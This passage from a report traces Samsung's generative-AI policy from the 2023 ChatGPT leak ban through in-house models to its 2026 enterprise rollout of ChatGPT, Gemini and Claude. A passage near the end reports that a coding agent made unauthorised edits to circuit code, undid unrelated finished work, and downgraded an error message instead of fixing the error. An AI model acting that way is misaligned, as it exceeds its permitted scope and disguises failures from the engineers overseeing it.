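In May 2023, products with better protection were also not quite ready. OpenAI was still working on a business version of ChatGPT, and Microsoft was reportedly preparing a private version for companies, which Gordon says might cost ten times as much as the ordinary one. Samsung said it was working on ways to stop employees from uploading sensitive information to outside services. A temporary ban would serve until one of these options was ready.

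Companies had alternatives to the public ChatGPT website other than a ban. POSCO and LG gave staff a chatbot inside the company's own systems. A company could also build its own chat window on OpenAI's API, which kept employees' text from being used for training and let the company record and filter what they typed. This would have been a less drastic way to address Samsung's stated fear that its secrets would become answers to other people's questions, since that fear depended on training. It would not have satisfied Samsung completely, because the text would still have gone to a server outside the company.

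The main drawback of a ban is lost productivity. Samsung acknowledged this in the memo, saying it wanted to use generative AI to improve "productivity and efficiency" and promising in-house tools for translation, summaries and software development. In GPT Newsroom's repost, a security professor argues that companies with bans give up this efficiency. Samsung published no estimate of the loss. Goldman Sachs restricted ChatGPT, but its software developers went on using generative AI to write and test code, according to Jo, although the bank would not name the service. Goldman evidently thought the tools were too useful for programming to give up. Two of the three Samsung employees had also wanted help with programming.

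Hyundai's block produced more specific complaints. The company gave employees H Chat Pro, its own service based on OpenAI's GPT models. One employee, who used ChatGPT for more than an hour a day, told Asia Business Daily that the replacement was extremely slow and often stopped in the middle of an answer. Another wanted to use the in-house tool for sensitive material and ordinary chatbots for routine tasks. That approach would rely on employees to judge what is sensitive, and the three people at Samsung had misjudged it.

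### Whether employees complied

A ban can also push employees towards shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. An employee who can't open ChatGPT on an office computer can open it on a phone, where the company can't see or limit the prompts. The employee may well be using a consumer account, whose chats OpenAI can train on. The threat of dismissal could make this worse, since someone who has pasted in the wrong file has a strong reason not to report it.

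In January 2023, before most of the bans, Fishbowl, a social network for professionals, surveyed 12,000 people. NYSSCPA reports that 43% of professionals were using ChatGPT or other AI tools, and that 70% of those who used ChatGPT at work had not told their bosses. This shows how little managers knew, but it does not measure disobedience, because most of these workers probably had no rule to break. Users of a social network are not a representative sample of workers, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

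Samsung has not published any figures on compliance with the DX ban, and the reports on the ban do not identify anyone the company dismissed under it. At Hyundai and Kia, the block was incomplete from the start. Some computers could still reach ChatGPT, and a company official said the cause may have been errors in applying complex security policies. Employees could also still use Microsoft's Copilot, because the carmakers' internal systems run on Microsoft software.

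Much of the public comment on these risks came from companies with something to sell. NYSSCPA cites two executives who spoke to Reuters in June 2023, the chief executive of Cloudflare and Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft. Cloudflare was marketing a service that stops certain data from leaving a company. Mehdi said it "makes sense" that companies would not want staff to use public chatbots for work, and Microsoft was by then reportedly preparing its private version. Both may have been right about the danger, but a security firm's estimate of how many employees leak data deserves more suspicion than a survey by someone with nothing to sell.

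## Samsung builds its own AI, then returns to ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Samsung had said its May 2023 ban on generative AI tools in DX would last only until it found a secure way to use them. For the next three years it relied mainly on tools it ran itself. Meanwhile, OpenAI changed the terms on which companies could use ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's terms after the leaks

On 25 April 2023 OpenAI added a setting that let ChatGPT users turn off chat history, which was a simpler way to keep their conversations out of training than its opt-out form. OpenAI would not train on new conversations held with history off. It would keep them for 30 days, review them only when needed to check for abuse, and then delete them. The setting did not cover earlier chats, including Samsung's.

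The Samsung leak probably had little to do with the change. CIO Dive mentioned the leak as background, but also reported that Italy's data protection authority had given OpenAI conditions for lifting its block on ChatGPT. One was that users must be able to refuse to have their data used for training. The switch also did very little for employers, because each employee could turn history back on at any time.

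The same day, OpenAI announced that it was working on a business subscription that, like the API, would not use customers' text for training by default. It launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, five months after the leaks. The table compares the consumer version with Enterprise in 2026. The Enterprise terms come from OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

| | Consumer ChatGPT | ChatGPT Enterprise |
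|---|---|---|
| Training use | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the organisation opts in |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat | Qualifying organisations set the period |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of the user's request, with security and legal exceptions | Follows the organisation's retention period; exempt from the 2025 court order to preserve chats |
| Administrator control | None for the employer | Company sign-on, permissions by role, usage figures, automatic removal of accounts |

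For an employer, administrator control may matter as much as the rule on training. In 2023 Samsung could not set the training option for its staff, and an employee who left the company kept the account and everything in it. With ChatGPT Enterprise, the company makes these decisions centrally for all staff.

### Samsung's own models

The chip division, DS, announced its plan for a ChatGPT substitute on 12 June 2023, six weeks after the DX ban began. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Introduce Customized AI Replacing ChatGPT Within This Year*, DS wanted a language model at least as good as GPT-3.5, which the free version of ChatGPT then used, and specialist Korean companies would help provide it. DS planned a basic service for December and a tool for searching internal company knowledge for the following February. The planned uses included translation, market analysis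 and summarising meeting minutes, which one of the three employees had used ChatGPT to do.

Kyung Kye-hyun, who ran DS, was plainly impressed by ChatGPT, the product he was trying to replace. In a lecture that month he said that an engineer with six years' experience had needed 60 minutes to write some code, while ChatGPT wrote and checked it in 10. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests why DS did not simply tell its engineers to work without such a tool.

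The division's tool became known as DS Assistant. In May 2024, Kyung wrote on LinkedIn that it was automating market and company analysis, translation, code generation and document writing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kyung Kye-hyun Samsung Electronics President "Samsung AI, Just Beginning"*.

Samsung released the first version of Samsung Gauss, its family of generative models, in November 2023. A year later, *Samsung Electronics unveils generative AI Gauss2 to assist employees* (Nam, 2024) described the second version, which could handle text, code and images together. By then more than 60% of software developers in DX were using code.i, a coding assistant that Samsung planned to improve with Gauss2. Most of them had few approved alternatives, so this high share is weak evidence that the assistant was good.

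Nam also reported that DS, the chip division, was prohibiting ChatGPT by November 2024. DS had kept limited access in 2023, while DX had none, so it had tightened its rule in between.

There is little direct evidence of how Samsung's models compared with ChatGPT. Samsung said that the two larger versions of Gauss2 beat leading open-source models on several measures, including coding, but Nam reports no comparison with the closed models employees were asking for. Some employees were dissatisfied. In October 2024 a union representing workers at several Samsung companies wrote to the chairman, Lee Jae-yong, asking for "the world's best tools" and arguing that ChatGPT Enterprise would take care of the security risk.

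In 2025 Samsung's DS division began using Meta's Llama 4, as Chen reported in *Samsung taps Llama 4 to close semiconductor gap with Hynix, Micron*. Meta lets companies download Llama and run it on their own computers. According to PhoneArena's *Samsung’s next Exynos chip will be made using Meta’s AI*, which relied on a translated report, DS kept the model cut off from outside networks, and the in-house model it had used before was considered weaker than outside ones. If so, DS could use another company's model without sending prompts to that company, which addressed its 2023 worry more completely than a contract could. This approach limited DS to models whose developers allowed downloads.

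In addition to using Gauss, DX began testing Cline, an open-source coding agent, in June 2025 after adapting it to Samsung's security system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces AI Coding Assistant 'Cline' for Developers*. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as writing a function and then a test for it.

### The pilot and the June 2026 opening

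In April and May 2026 Samsung piloted Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude with about 2,500 employees and asked which they preferred. On 26 May it announced that DX staff would get outside AI services in June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. The news reports give no results from the pilot. Samsung can't have used it to choose between the three services, since it went on to adopt all of them.

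Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported in late May that Samsung would give access only to employees who had completed security training. That would be stricter than in March 2023, when DS opened ChatGPT to employees with only a written notice. But the report described a plan, and Samsung was still working out its detailed rules. The Asia Business Daily's article on the same announcement and the main Korean reports on the launch do not mention the requirement. Samsung probably did impose it, but the length and content of the training are not public.

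On 9 June the Samsung group said that all its affiliates would begin using outside AI that month. DX opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its staff on Friday 12 June. Han (2026) reported in *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'* that all three were enterprise editions. Gauss stayed in use alongside them because it connects to Samsung's internal systems, a company official told Nam (2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*).

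On 21 June OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, its coding agent, would go to all Samsung Electronics employees in South Korea and all DX employees worldwide. OpenAI called it one of its largest deployments at an organisation. The deal covers employees of DS, the division where the leaks had happened, only in South Korea.

### What the chip division could use, and when

Accounts of DS's use of AI tools in June 2026 conflict. In *Samsung adopts ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex across global workforce*, Gülen (2026) wrote that the division was already using Claude, opened access to ChatGPT on 12 June, the same day as DX, and would add Gemini later in the year.

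Korean reporters contradict the part about ChatGPT. Nam wrote on 11 June that DS had not set a schedule for outside AI services. Four days after the DX launch, Song (2026), in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, still described DS as "pushing to adopt" ChatGPT and Gemini. On 22 June, Han reported that the rollout was so far limited to DX and that observers expected DS to follow. Gülen also dates Samsung's letter of intent with OpenAI to September 2025, but the companies signed it on 1 October, so the Korean reports are safer to rely on for dates.

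Gülen was probably right about Claude, at least for part of the division. *Samsung accelerates SoC design in South Korea with Claude, narrowing Qualcomm gap* (Jeong, 2026) reported in August that System LSI, the DS business that designs processors, had opened Claude Code to its software developers about three months earlier. That puts the opening in May, before the DX launch. That access would explain why Song listed only ChatGPT and Gemini as services DS still wanted.

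The most likely sequence is that some DS developers had Claude Code in May, DX staff got all three services on 12 June, and OpenAI's deal of 21 June entitled DS staff in South Korea to use ChatGPT, which they had not yet been able to do. The date DS switched it on is unclear. By August Samsung was using ChatGPT and Gemini in research and manufacturing as well as marketing, according to TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*, which does not name the divisions involved.

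### Why Samsung changed its mind

Better contract terms made the decision possible but do not explain its timing. OpenAI had sold a version of ChatGPT that kept customers' data out of training since August 2023, and the union had pointed to it in October 2024, but Samsung waited until 2026. If training on its prompts had been the only obstacle, Samsung could have adopted it almost three years earlier.

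New internal controls don't explain the timing either, because Samsung was still building many of them when it opened access. In early June it planned to allow full use of outside AI while building security systems to control the risk, according to Digital Today's *samsung to roll out generative ai across all work*.

Competitive pressure fits the timing best, and it is the reason Samsung itself stressed. *Samsung launches sweeping AI transformation under Lee Jae-yong* (Kim, 2026) described a fear inside the group of falling behind unless it changed how it worked. Lee, the chairman, had called for AI in every part of the business in his New Year's address, and the group arranged training for about 2,300 executives by 12 August. After that call, a division head who kept ChatGPT blocked would have had to justify the decision. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, told Song that companies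 knew the security risks and had judged the benefits greater.

DS had reasoned similarly when it let employees use ChatGPT in March 2023. By 2026 the tools could do far more, so going without them was a bigger disadvantage.

Samsung also had commercial reasons to be on good terms with OpenAI. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer* that Samsung was to supply memory chips for OpenAI's data centres under the October 2025 letter of intent. Gülen adds that in late 2025 Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, signed up to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, which would have been awkward to sell if the group banned it. In its announcement, OpenAI presents the workplace deal as an extension of the chip partnership.

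These ties may well have influenced the size of the ChatGPT deal, but there is no evidence that OpenAI made its chip orders depend on it. The ties also cannot explain why DX gave staff access to two rival products, Gemini and Claude, on the same day. Samsung would have been unlikely to do that if it were mainly doing OpenAI a favour. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 12일부터 챗GPT·제미나이·클로드 도입...AX 본격화*, reported an industry view that Samsung wanted to avoid depending on a single AI supplier.

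### Which of the 2023 risks remain

The business terms address the fear in Samsung's 2023 memo that its secrets would appear in answers to other people. Samsung cannot inspect the training data to verify OpenAI's promise not to train on Enterprise chats, but it now has a contract to enforce.

OpenAI now tells business customers that their data "always remains confidential", a promise it did not make to ChatGPT users in March 2023. That should strengthen Samsung's claim to trade secret protection, although the wording of Samsung's contract with OpenAI is not public.

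The text still leaves the company. OpenAI encrypts it in transit and in storage, but the model has to work on readable text, so encryption does not hide a prompt from OpenAI's own systems. Eligible customers can have their data stored in South Korea, but OpenAI offers a guaranteed region for generating answers only in the United States or Europe, so a prompt stored in South Korea may still be processed abroad. OpenAI also advertises a policy of keeping no data, but only for the API.

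A software fault like the one of 20 March 2023, or a theft, could therefore still expose a chat. ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt from the 2025 order to preserve chats, but another court could decide differently. The contract also doesn't stop employees from pasting the wrong file or using a personal account on a phone, though an approved tool makes the personal account less tempting.

Agents add a risk that hardly existed in 2023. Each of the three employees chose what to paste into ChatGPT, but Codex and Claude Code can open files themselves. An agent looking for the cause of an error may read a dozen related files and send their contents to the provider's model, even if the engineer never considered whether those files were confidential. A 1,024-byte limit on what a person types would not prevent this.

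Agents can also make unwanted changes. TechRadar, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reported that Claude Code tried to modify circuit code at System LSI without authorisation. It also undid finished work unrelated to its task, and once downgraded an error message instead of fixing the error. None of these incidents was a leak, but an agent that ignores limits on what it may edit might also ignore limits on what it may read. Mistakes are also very hard to correct once they reach a finished chip. Samsung's engineers check everything the tool produces before anyone else uses it.

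Samsung has kept using it because the gains look large. Jeong reported that a chip design check engineers had expected to take more than a month took two days, and that a second-year engineer finished another month's work in one day. These are success stories from inside the company and probably not typical, but even a fraction of that speedup would matter to a business with about 6,000 employees competing against Qualcomm, which has about 52,000.

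### Security work from June to December 2026

As Samsung opened access, 15 of its companies were recruiting people for AI security and governance, 서 (2026) reported in June in *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전*. Their concerns included data leaks and the misuse of permissions, which is more serious when software carries out the work itself. Samsung and its rival SK hynix had also begun using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, to look for security threats, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Enters the 'Semiconductor Security War'... Samsung, SK hynix Deploy Mythos*.

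In November the Samsung Compliance Committee, an outside panel that monitors legal compliance at the group's main companies, discussed the legal and ethical risks of AI. *삼성준법위, AI 시대 준법경영 논의…법적·윤리적 위험 대응* (조, 2026) lists information leaks and misuse of AI among the problems the committee said companies must prepare for. Samsung was already concerned about both in the spring of 2023.

Samsung has not given up on building its own tools. Lee (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Samsung weighs in-house AI as foreign software fees surge*, that the company was considering replacing an important yield-analysis tool in DS with in-house AI. The reason this time was the rising price of foreign software. One of the programs leaked in 2023 had also dealt with yield.
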